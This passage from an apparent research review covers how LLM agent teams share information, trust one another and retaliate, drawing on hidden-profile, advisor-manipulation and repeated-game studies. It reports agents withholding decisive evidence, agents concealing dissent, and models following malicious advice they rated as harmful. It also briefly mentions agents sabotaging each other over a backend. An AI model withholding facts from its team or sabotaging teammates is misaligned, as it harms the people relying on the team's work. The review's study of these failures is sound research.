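The team switches to B only if t is above 0.625. Listeners who put t at 0.6 still think the sender is probably trustworthy, but they stay with the other service. So a modest loss of trust can waste a decisive fact. (If the sender really deserves a t of 0.4, staying put is the right decision. The fact is wasted only when the listeners trust the sender less than it deserves.)

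How much trust the listeners need also depends on what they suspect. This example assumes that an untrustworthy agent's report is useless. If they instead fear a liar, which sends the report with probability 0.1 when B is right and 0.9 when B is wrong, they need to be about 81% sure that the sender is honest before they switch.

Even at t = 0.4, a second, independent report would raise the belief in B to 56%. But when only one agent holds the fact, no other agent can send that report.

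### Groups that miss what they jointly know

Psychologists study this situation with hidden profile tasks, which are group decisions where the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and the facts only one member knows favour the right one. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two job candidates. Candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good and six bad. Every judge knows all of A's bad points and all of B's good ones, but only two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones. Each judge therefore prefers B, and they can discover the mistake only by combining what they know.

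In the same August 2026 study as the sabotage over the backend, Anthropic gave tasks like this to groups of four agents. Each group discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments or two properties, and then voted. Each model did this 400 times. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so the other models' groups did about as well as chance, or worse.

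The agents could succeed in these tasks only if the one with the decisive fact recognised its importance and the others believed it over the apparent consensus. Anthropic's scores don't measure these two conditions separately.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) looked more closely at where the facts go missing, using HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks they built. In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people during a disaster. The shared facts make West City, reached by a bridge, and East Town, reached through a tunnel, look better than North Hill. Each agent also knows a different one of four further facts: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire has blocked the truck.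 None of these facts settles much alone, so an agent could easily leave its own out without meaning any harm.

Across 15 models, agents in groups ended on the right answer 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. People also find these tasks hard. On three of them, human participants were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% of the time when they had all the facts from the start, compared with 23.3% and 73.3% for GPT-4.1. Larger groups of agents did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

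### Most of the facts go unsaid

Li and colleagues then tested two changes on 18 of the tasks. In one, an extra agent summarised the discussion after each round. In the other, every agent had to state all its facts in the first round.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a summarising agent | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Every agent states all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

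Once the facts were shared, the agents used them. Forced disclosure would have helped much less if the agents had routinely disbelieved each other, so this is good evidence that the main problem in HiddenBench is agents not sharing what they know. The improvement may be exaggerated, because the baselines look oddly low given that Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55% on the full benchmark. But the scores after disclosure are high by any comparison.

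However, forced disclosure is a fairly easy test of whether agents believe each other, because all the private facts arrive together, before any agent has settled on an answer. An agent that raises a conflicting fact after three others have agreed is in a much weaker position, and its teammates might still discount it.

Asking agents to share information was less effective than forcing them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 36.7% with a prompt saying that agents had different information, and to 46.7% with an instruction to share everything. Li and colleagues also found that agents instructed to be "very conflictual" were right individually 25.8% of the time, about as often as "very cooperative" ones (24.2%), but their groups never reached a correct majority. Here hostility seems to have prevented agreement more than it prevented individual agents from finding the answer.

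A single adversarial agent affected the models differently. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, apparently because it stopped the other agents from agreeing too early, but it cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%.

### Giving in to the majority

The HiddenBench models date from 2025. A more recent study by Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, ran similar tests on nine models in August and September 2026. They used HiddenBench, two other benchmarks and their own hidden profile task. In each round, they recorded the answer each agent gave the group and separately asked it the same question, telling it that nobody would see the reply. If an agent privately disagreed with the majority but publicly gave the majority's answer, they counted this as concealed dissent.

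Their mathematical model has three quantities. The first, c, is how often an agent conceals its dissent when it has some. The second, a, is how often an agent that does so also adopts the majority's answer in private. The third, γ, is the net rate at which visible disagreement leads agents to the right answer. When almost everyone is wrong, the number of agents that are privately right is multiplied in each round by

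1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The term ca is the loss from agents that go along with the majority and end up agreeing with it. The term (1 − c)γ is the gain from dissent that agents express. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, c* is about 0.55. The correct minority then grows by 16% per round if agents conceal their dissent 40% of the time, but if they conceal it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17% per round and the group stays wrong.

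Discussion outperformed a simple vote by a smaller margin in settings where c was further above c*, as this model predicts. This held on three of the four benchmarks and was unclear on the fourth. Agents concealed less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

Mansuri and colleagues also controlled c directly in four models. Discussion helped very little when every dissenting agent had to state the majority's answer. Requiring them all to state their own answer helped only GPT-4o-mini. In the other three models, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash, public and private answers already matched, so the agents weren't hiding any disagreement. Models that reason before answering tended to adopt the majority's answer in private as well, which is closer to too much trust than to too little. They did so less when the researchers switched reasoning off.

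The reasoning models tended to share evidence for their own answer and leave out clues that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive evidence more often but used it less. Selective sharing could be strategic, but each message had room for at most one private clue, so an agent may simply pick the one that supports its recommendation.

### Discounting without suspicion

Listeners, too, can undervalue a fact without doubting the agent that reported it. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a list of facts from a group and asked it to make the final decision. Each fact had a tag naming the agents that held it. Five facts supported the right option, three favoured a competitor and four were irrelevant.

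In the classic hidden profile, where only one agent held each supporting fact and every agent held the misleading ones, accuracy rose by 13 to 24 percentage points when the researchers removed the name tags on the facts or shuffled them at random. The model had been giving extra weight to facts with many names attached. That would make sense if four agents had each checked a fact independently, but here all four had received the same briefing. Facts held by a single agent lost influence as a result, even though the tags contained nothing that cast doubt on anyone's honesty.

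When the agents held real discussions instead of following a script, most of the damage happened earlier. A model that read the full transcript made less accurate decisions than one that read no notes.

### What would show that distrust is at work

Agents that trust each other completely can still conform, pool facts badly or decide by majority, so low scores on hidden profile tasks are weak evidence of distrust. To test whether distrust is involved, researchers need to vary how much reason the agents have to trust each other while keeping the facts the same.

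*Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (Toma and Butera, 2009) tested how competition affects information sharing between people. Groups of three French students had to work out who was to blame for a road accident. All three had the same 19 clues, and each also had three private clues that they knew the others lacked. Some groups had to reach a joint decision. In the others, each member tried to be the first to offer the best solution. All three members found the culprit in 14 of 15 cooperative groups but in only 5 of 15 competitive ones. Private clues made up 65% of the clues mentioned in cooperative groups and 38% in competitive ones. Both kinds of group mentioned the common clues to a similar extent, so the competitors were withholding the valuable private clues rather than just saying less overall.

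A second experiment gave similar results (12 of 14 groups against 3 of 14) and added three questions about mistrust. In the statistical analysis, mistrust accounted for both the withholding and people's reluctance to rule out their first suspects. But one of the questions asked whether participants had hesitated to communicate information, which is nearly the same as the withholding that mistrust was supposed to explain. The competitors also wanted to win, which is a reason to hide clues even from people they trusted.

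*Keeping up appearances* reports the same pattern in three studies of people who didn't identify with their group. These people withheld important private information but shared plenty of important facts that everybody already had. Researchers could look for this in agents. An agent that is bad at pooling information should omit facts more or less regardless of who is listening, while a distrustful one should withhold useful facts from the teammate it distrusts and still tell the others.

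The cleanest test of a listener's trust would be to run the same discussion twice and change only the sender's record. If the listener's belief moves less when the sender has a bad record, trust explains the difference. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a method that could measure this. A model reads a description of a person who reports the colour of a chip drawn from an urn, then gives the probability that the chip came from a particular urn. In nine of ten configurations, the models combined the evidence correctly to within rounding, so their answers show how much weight they gave the reporter.

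The same calculation works for the payment services. If L is the likelihood ratio implied by the change in an agent's belief, then

t = 1.25 × (L − 1) / (L + 1)

If an agent's belief in B rises from 25% to 45%, L is about 2.45, which means the agent is treating the sender as about 53% likely to be trustworthy.

Prompts that mention trust usually change other things as well. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to HiddenBench that told agents not to assume that disagreement means deception, and also to ask targeted questions and share evidence that others may lack. The advice about questions and evidence could help a group do better even if its members had never suspected each other.

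### Believing too much and telling too much

Agents can also trust each other too readily. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, but one also lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others.

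Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even as one scout lied more often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the agents with two simple rules, one of believing every scout and one of ignoring the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule.

An agent that trusts too much may also reveal too much. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 1,488 exchanges in which one agent held sensitive data and another asked for help. For example, a project manager might need the total payroll for a budget but not each employee's salary. The researchers set the holder's trust in the other agent to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and measured how often the holder revealed more than the task needed. As trust increased from 0.1 to 0.9, this rate rose from 12% to 50% for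 DeepSeek, from 13% to 56% for Qwen, from 5% to 41% for GPT and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B.

The experiment's design partly determined the direction of this result. The trust setting controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it added, so a higher setting directly permitted more disclosure. The result therefore doesn't show that agents loosen their own rules as they come to trust someone.

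Xu and colleagues also conclude that trust makes the task more likely to succeed, which would make this a paradox, but that conclusion is poorly supported. The success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its rates of over-exposure. An open agent is plausibly more useful, but these figures don't show it.

Splitting sensitive information among several holders reduced over-exposure without lowering trust. At the highest trust setting, over-exposure fell from 71% to 38% for Llama-3-8B and from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek.

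### Why one level of trust can't fix both errors

Raising an agent's trust in all its teammates at once mostly exchanges one error for another, because the agent ignores fewer good reports but believes more lies. Lowering its trust in all of them has the opposite effect.

The payment example shows why. Suppose one teammate deserves a t of 0.9 and another deserves 0.2, and each sends 100 reports in favour of an option that starts at 3 to 1 against. The option is right in about 67 of the first teammate's cases and 32 of the second's. An agent with a high general level of trust acts on every report and decides correctly about 99 times out of 200. An agent with a low level acts on none and is right about 101 times. An agent that believes the first teammate and ignores the second is right about 136 times. No general level of trust comes close, because it applies equally to both teammates.

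Anthropic makes a similar argument and points out that human trust is conditional. Its results also suggest that models differ in more than their general level of trust. Mythos 5 was the best model at both resisting the lying scout and solving hidden profiles. If it were just more suspicious, we would expect it to do well on the first test and badly on the second. The comparison is loose, since hidden profile tasks also require agents to speak up, but it suggests that a model can get better at judging whom to believe.

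*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on the same tasks. Six recent models had to find a safe download, avoid a scam listing or choose the code change that fixed a security hole. An advisor that knew the right answer gave them either helpful or malicious suggestions. The researchers also tested a general warning that the advice might be manipulative, and a "vigilance harness", which estimates the value of each suggested action separately from the advisor's arguments and updates a trust score for that advisor. The table gives approximate success rates, calculated from the average changes reported in the paper. Without an advisor, the models succeeded about 71% of the time.

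| | Malicious advisor | Helpful advisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| General warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The warning recovered 18 points when the advice was bad and lost almost 16 when it was good. On these figures, it helps overall only if at least 46% of advisors are malicious, which would be very unusual. The harness protected the models much better, but it gave up about 17 of the 20 points that a helpful advisor added. Robinson and colleagues nevertheless describe it as largely keeping the benefit of good advice. Its scores are close to those with no advisor, so it seems to have worked mainly by ignoring advice. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

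The models failed even though they could tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested actions from −1 to 1, the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The models often followed suggestions that they would have rated as harmful if asked.

Agents may also neglect a teammate's track record even when they have it. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave two small models five earlier rounds of answers from a peer that was always right and a peer that was always wrong. After training the models on this set-up, they made the reliable peer wrong and the unreliable peer right on the final question. A model that relied on the record should have done very badly, but accuracy never fell by more than 11 percentage points and sometimes rose, because the models were mostly judging the current answers.

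Zhou and colleagues then made the models assess each peer's record before they saw the new question. This raised untrained Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 50% to 76% on programming problems, where peers gave answers without explanations. Real teammates are harder to assess because few are always right or always wrong. One that writes excellent database code may still report test results carelessly.

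## How retaliation and memory keep distrust going

One accident can start a long conflict if each side keeps responding to what the other did last. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the usual points, with the first player's score listed first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
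| --- | --- | --- |
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. If the same players meet for many rounds, cooperating can earn more overall, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines retaliation as defecting in the round right after the opponent defects. A player who cooperates in that round has forgiven the defection.

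The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects once by mistake. In the next round, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They keep taking turns to defect, averaging 2.5 points each a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, which Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) call a "death spiral" in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*.

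### How quickly cooperation decays

Suppose each player has a probability e of making a mistake in any round, which means doing the opposite of what it intended. Let p(t) be the probability that a player cooperates in round t. A player cooperates in the next round if its partner cooperated and it makes no mistake, or if its partner defected and it does make one:

p(t+1) = (1 − e)p(t) + e(1 − p(t)) = e + (1 − 2e)p(t)

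Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p(t+1) − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p(t) − ½)

The gap between p and one half therefore shrinks by the same factor every round, so cooperation approaches 50% for any e above zero and below one half. With e = 0.05, the gap shrinks by 10% per round. Starting from full cooperation, p falls to about 67% after 10 rounds (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰). In the long run, all four outcomes in the table become equally common, and the players average 2.25 points.

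Forgiveness prevents most of this loss. If each player intends to forgive a defection with probability g, then

p(t+1) = e + (1 − 2e)(p(t) + g(1 − p(t)))

With e = 0.05 and g = 1/3, this becomes 0.35 + 0.6p(t). Cooperation settles at 87.5%, and the players average 2.86 points per round. Payne and Alloui-Cros use a version of "generous" tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections, which would settle at about 74%. Grim trigger, at the other extreme, never cooperates again after one defection. With the same error rate, two grim trigger players have only a 36% chance of getting through ten rounds without an accidental defection.

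This is a model of the mechanism, not a measurement of any AI system. It also doesn't require distrust, since the players copy each other without considering why the other defected. A language model's response can depend on the reason, so it might retaliate more or less than tit-for-tat.

### What language models do after a defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3.

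GPT-4 may have refused to cooperate out of self-interest rather than distrust. The refusal seemed to come from distrust because it ended once GPT-4 had an innocent explanation for its partner's behavior. But GPT-4 also defected in every round when the researchers told it exactly what its partner, a program, would do, and defecting earns the most points against a partner that will cooperate regardless.

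*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used a more informative method. They described each possible outcome of the previous round to a model 50 times and recorded its next move. The first three columns of results below show how often four of the models cooperated. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows what would happen if two copies of a model were cooperating and one defected by mistake.

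| Model | After only its partner defected | After only it defected | After both defected | After one mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | The copies take turns defecting |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | Cooperation returns after about 10 rounds |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Both defect from then on |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | Cooperation returns after about 4 rounds |

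Claude Sonnet 4 seems forgiving because it always cooperates after mutual defection, but after one mistake, two copies would still get stuck taking turns, one retaliating while the other cooperates. Llama 3.3 would recover fastest because it sometimes doesn't retaliate when the other agent defects.

However, a tendency to retaliate does no harm until an agent defects, and these models rarely defected first. When Pal and colleagues had the models play ten rounds against each other, every model cooperated in every round, except that GPT-5 defected in the last round if it knew the game was about to end.

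*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured retaliation in 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. Affonso calls the Claude model a "strict reciprocator" and the Gemini model a "grudge-holder" that plays something like grim trigger.

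These figures can't support that distinction. Tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection, so it would score 0% and count as a grudge-holder, although it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. To detect a grudge, we need to know what a model does once its partner has gone back to cooperating. The two models also faced different opponents. Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs, while Gemini 3 Flash also played against other language models. Even 4.5% is a low rate of forgiveness, because in the model above, with a 5% error rate, it would raise long-run cooperation only from 50% to about 64%.

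### The agent that lost out

Newer models often cooperate after a defection, but the agent that was wronged tends to be less willing to do so than the one that defected. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told two copies of a model how their last round had supposedly gone. Each copy could send an apology before choosing its next move. The table shows how often each copy then cooperated when the first copy had defected and apologised.

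| Model | Only the first defected: first / second cooperates | Both defected: first / second cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% / 46% | 99% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% / 76% | 79% / 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% / 21% | 49% / 50% |

The second copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always cooperated after both copies had defected, but less than half the time after only the first copy had defected. Losing 10 points to a partner that lost none seems to make it much less willing to cooperate than a shared loss does.

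The experiment ended after that one move, so we can't tell whether the second copy would have stopped after retaliating once or kept defecting. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), retaliation ended quickly. The players chose numbers, and a higher number from one player reduced the other's profit. When the researchers made the opponent choose a high number in round 6, the agent raised its own number. When the opponent made an unusually generous choice in round 7, the agent immediately went back to cooperating. This was a single demonstration and may not be typical.

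### Why a longer memory could make things worse

An agent with a long memory may keep retaliating for a defection that an agent with a short memory would have forgotten. Suppose an agent's partner defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, and the agent retaliates whenever its record contains a defection. If the record covers the last two rounds, the agent will retaliate about 2% of the time. If it covers the last 80, the agent will retaliate about 55% of the time, even though the partner is just as reliable.

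In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens, using seven open-weight models and four games. Two or three copies of a model played together for up to 500 rounds. The copies had information that another round would almost certainly follow, which gave them a reason to protect the relationship. The researchers varied how many past rounds the copies could see, from none to 80. In one of the games, the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. Some of the results are below, as percentages of cooperative moves.

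| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 99 | 92 | 36 | 17 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 82 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 94 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 73 | 75 | 50 | 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15 | 22 | 38 | 40 | 38 | 35 |

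Liu and colleagues report that longer memory damages cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, but they count every combination where cooperation didn't stay at 95% or more. One of these is Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 38% to 35% as memory grew from 2 to 80 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost without exception at every memory length from 1 to 80 rounds. Cooperation does collapse for some models, but the effect is less general than "18 of 28" suggests.

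The contents of the record matter more than its length. Liu and colleagues gave agents in the trust game an 80-round record in which they had replaced 78 rounds with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested, which is a reasonable response because the invented record showed a reliable partner.

They also paired agents that could see 80 rounds of history with agents that could see only two. With Llama-4-Scout in the trust game, the agent with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner. Because both were playing the same game, the long record in an agent's own prompt seems to make it defect, rather than something about the game as a whole.

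It is less clear that distrust explains the effect of longer memory on cooperation. Liu and colleagues counted words in the agents' written reasoning. As memory grew, the agents used words about betrayal, such as "betray" and "risk", about as often, but used words about the benefits of future cooperation, such as "trust" and "sustain", less often (57% less for GPT-OSS-20B). To test whether this change affected cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning. Its cooperation with 80 rounds of memory rose to between 96% and 100% in all four games. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

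Reasoning before each move often made the collapse worse. With 80 rounds of memory, in the game where it did worst, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered immediately, but 6.9% of the time when it had to write out its reasoning first. None of the seven models is close to today's best, so we don't know whether current agents, which usually reason before they act, have the same problem.

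### A hundred agents that can move away

In a working team, an agent may be able to avoid a colleague it distrusts instead of retaliating. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma that allows this in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*. They placed 100 agents on a square map, where each agent played with every neighbour within a certain distance. At each of 500 steps, an agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and where to move. Closer neighbours had a larger effect on its payoff. They gave each agent scores for five personality traits, including agreeableness, and told it to maximise its total payoff.

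The researchers varied how many past meetings with each neighbour an agent could see, from none to three. They ran each version ten times with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Past meetings visible | Cooperation rate | Average number of neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 |

Without memory, the agents gathered into one large cooperative cluster. When they remembered one past meeting, small clusters kept forming and collapsing. When they remembered three, the agents quickly scattered and nearly all defected.

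Most of the drop in cooperation came with the first remembered meeting. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, with agents cooperating far more with one round of memory than with none. One likely reason is that Hishiki and colleagues always showed agents whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so even an agent with no memory could recognise a cooperative neighbour. Remembering one meeting therefore added very little information, and it's surprising that it reduced cooperation so much. The record did list what the agent had gained or lost, and perhaps seeing its past losses made the agent more cautious.

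The personality scores contributed to the effect. Without them, memory still reduced cooperation, but only from 96% to 51%. When agents had the scores and could see one past meeting, more agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55) and more neurotic ones cooperated less (−0.23).

To find out how the agents interpreted their memories, Hishiki and colleagues took sentences from their reasoning that contained words like "past" or "remember". A program scored the tone of each sentence from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Over the whole experiment, the average fell from about 0.85 with no memory to −0.45 with three past meetings. Defection was widespread by the end in the versions with memory, which gave the agents many bad experiences to write about, so the researchers also looked at the first 30 steps alone. In those steps, the average fell from about 0.4 with no memory to −0.1 with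 three past meetings, the only version in which it was below zero.

This is weak evidence that memory makes Gemini 2.0 Flash interpret its partners more negatively. Cooperation could already have started to break down within 30 steps, and a sentence like "this neighbour defected last time" may score as negative even if it's just an accurate report. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also unusually uncooperative. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 12.5% of the time after its partner had cooperated, compared with 83.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

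The first version of the paper also reported that memory had the opposite effect on Gemma 3:4b, a small open-weight model from Google, raising cooperation from 28% with no memory to 77% with memory of three past meetings. The revised version leaves out the Gemma results until the researchers have validated them, so we can't yet use them to judge whether the effect of memory depends on the model.

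### Attitudes and accidental defections

Experimenters can also instruct agents to be aggressive or selfish and see how their partners respond. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds.

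With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies always cooperated with each other. They cooperated in only 37% of rounds against its aggressive strategies. The aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points in those matches and the cooperative ones averaged 1.55, although both could have had 3. Aggression provoked retaliation, which lowered the aggressor's score too.

Willis and colleagues also ran matches in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite, as in the error model above. With these errors, two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25 points in the long run. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62, so they must have forgiven some defections. Claude's averaged 2.07, worse than tit-for-tat, although they had scored 2.99 without errors. When the researchers began by describing the game as a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, Claude's score with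 errors rose to 2.51. They suggest that the realistic setting helped Claude recognise that a hostile move might be an accident.

When Pal and colleagues added the instruction "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models also switched to defecting almost all the time. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two GPT players instructed to care about fairness cooperated nearly 100% of the time, but the rate fell below 20% when one of them had a selfish partner.

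In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave agents cooperative or selfish personalities and had them play in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. GPT-4o agents defected more and more over ten rounds. This could be retaliation building up, but the researchers don't separate defections made in response to a partner's defection from those an agent starts itself. Llama 4 Maverick agents lost fewer points on average in Vietnamese than in English or Arabic, so the language of the prompt can also affect how well two agents work together.

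### When agents share a goal

All of these games reward defection, at least in the short run. Most agent teams share a goal, though, unlike the agents that fought over the backend. If agent A in the web shop hides the new field name from B to get even, the shop breaks and A fails too. We can represent this by splitting the points in the first table equally between the two players. Each player then gets 3 points if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. A player now does best by cooperating even when its partner has just defected, because retaliating would lower its own score as well as its partner's. The harmony game described earlier works the same way, and three recent reasoning models always cooperated in it.

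Teams are still vulnerable. Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move, not on points, so agents that copy each other's conduct would get stuck in the same way whatever their goal. Chen's experiments with gifts suggest that many models do copy the conduct they see in their records. A defection is also harder to recognise in a team than in a game, so B might retaliate for a message that A forgot to send. But B can ask A what happened, which players in most of these games can't do.

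When agents on a team start a new session, they often know about an old conflict only from the logs, notes and commit messages they read. Researchers could test whether these records prolong distrust by giving two agents, A and B, the same goal, having one of B's changes accidentally erase A's work, and varying how much of the log A can read in later sessions. If A announced fewer of its changes when the log still showed the accident, the record would be prolonging distrust even though neither agent had anything to gain from it.

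## How often distrust explains failures in ordinary agent teams

Experimenters caused most of the distrust described so far by giving agents conflicting orders, a warning, a label or a hostile personality. To find out how much distrust matters in ordinary use, researchers can collect traces (full records of what the agents wrote and did) from teams that nobody set up to quarrel, and work out why those teams failed. Several groups have done this and sorted the failures into taxonomies, or lists of named types. None has a category for distrust, so we have to look for it under the categories for things it might cause, such as ignored messages and withheld information.

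### Debates that end in the wrong answer

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran teams of open-weight models on 7,300 tasks from eight datasets. The tasks included answering questions about finance, medicine and ethics, and writing short programs. In most tasks, each agent first answered alone. It then saw the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and could revise its answer for up to four more rounds. The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, and the researchers studied the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round.

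GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, did most of the labelling. One trace could get several labels. To check the results, three people read each of 200 randomly chosen traces. They first described the errors in their own words, without seeing the taxonomy. Of the errors they found, 93% fitted one of its specific labels.

Only 456 of the failed traces (14%) had a communication failure:

| Communication failure | Traces | Share of all 3,211 |
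| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent contributed little or nothing | 186 | 5.8% |
| Agents ignored evidence or barely challenged weak reasoning | 156 | 4.9% |
| Agents interpreted the task differently | 98 | 3.1% |
| Poor information sharing | 29 | 0.9% |
| Dogmatic disagreement | 5 | 0.2% |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 0.03% |

The label closest to open distrust is dogmatic disagreement, where agents hold to incompatible positions regardless of the evidence. It applied to about one failure in 640. Premature consensus, where agents agree before checking the answer, applied to 1,913 failures, or 60%. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* describes a related tendency to average the views of experts and non-experts. Teams that did this more performed worse, but it also made them harder for an adversarial agent to mislead.

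Missing facts mattered far more than anything in the table. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, access to relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

The small numbers in the table still don't prove that distrust was rare. In many of these debates, agents had the same information and had to publish their answers, so they had little to withhold. The counts also depend on how the taxonomy labels behavior. Only one trace is labeled as sycophancy, but in 1,053 others, agents converged because others agreed or sounded confident. Most people would call that sycophantic too, though the taxonomy gives it a different label.

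Distrust could be spread across other labels in the same way. Agents ignored a correction or barely adopted it in 697 traces, and in another category, of 494 traces, they ignored a useful correction, warning or test result. Even if these groups don't overlap, they make up at most 37% of the failures. Judging by the labels alone, quiet distrust could have played a part in anywhere from hardly any failures to more than a third.

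The order of events suggests that distrust explains a small share of failures. After a premature consensus, agents were 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction as they were at the same stage of a debate with no premature consensus. This looks more like agents sticking to an answer they had already agreed on than distrusting whoever offered the correction, though Pitre and colleagues point out that such patterns don't establish causes.

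### Withholding without a motive

The best-known taxonomy is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts developed its 14 types of failure by reading about 150 traces of agents doing programming and mathematics, without fixing the categories in advance. Three people's labels were inconsistent at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Cemri and colleagues rewrote the definitions until kappa averaged 0.88, then had OpenAI's o1 label 1,642 traces from seven systems for building agent teams.

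One of the 14 failure types is information withholding. In the paper's example, an agent that handles a phone app doesn't tell its supervisor what format a username must have. The supervisor doesn't ask, and the login fails repeatedly. Nothing in the example suggests that either agent distrusted the other.

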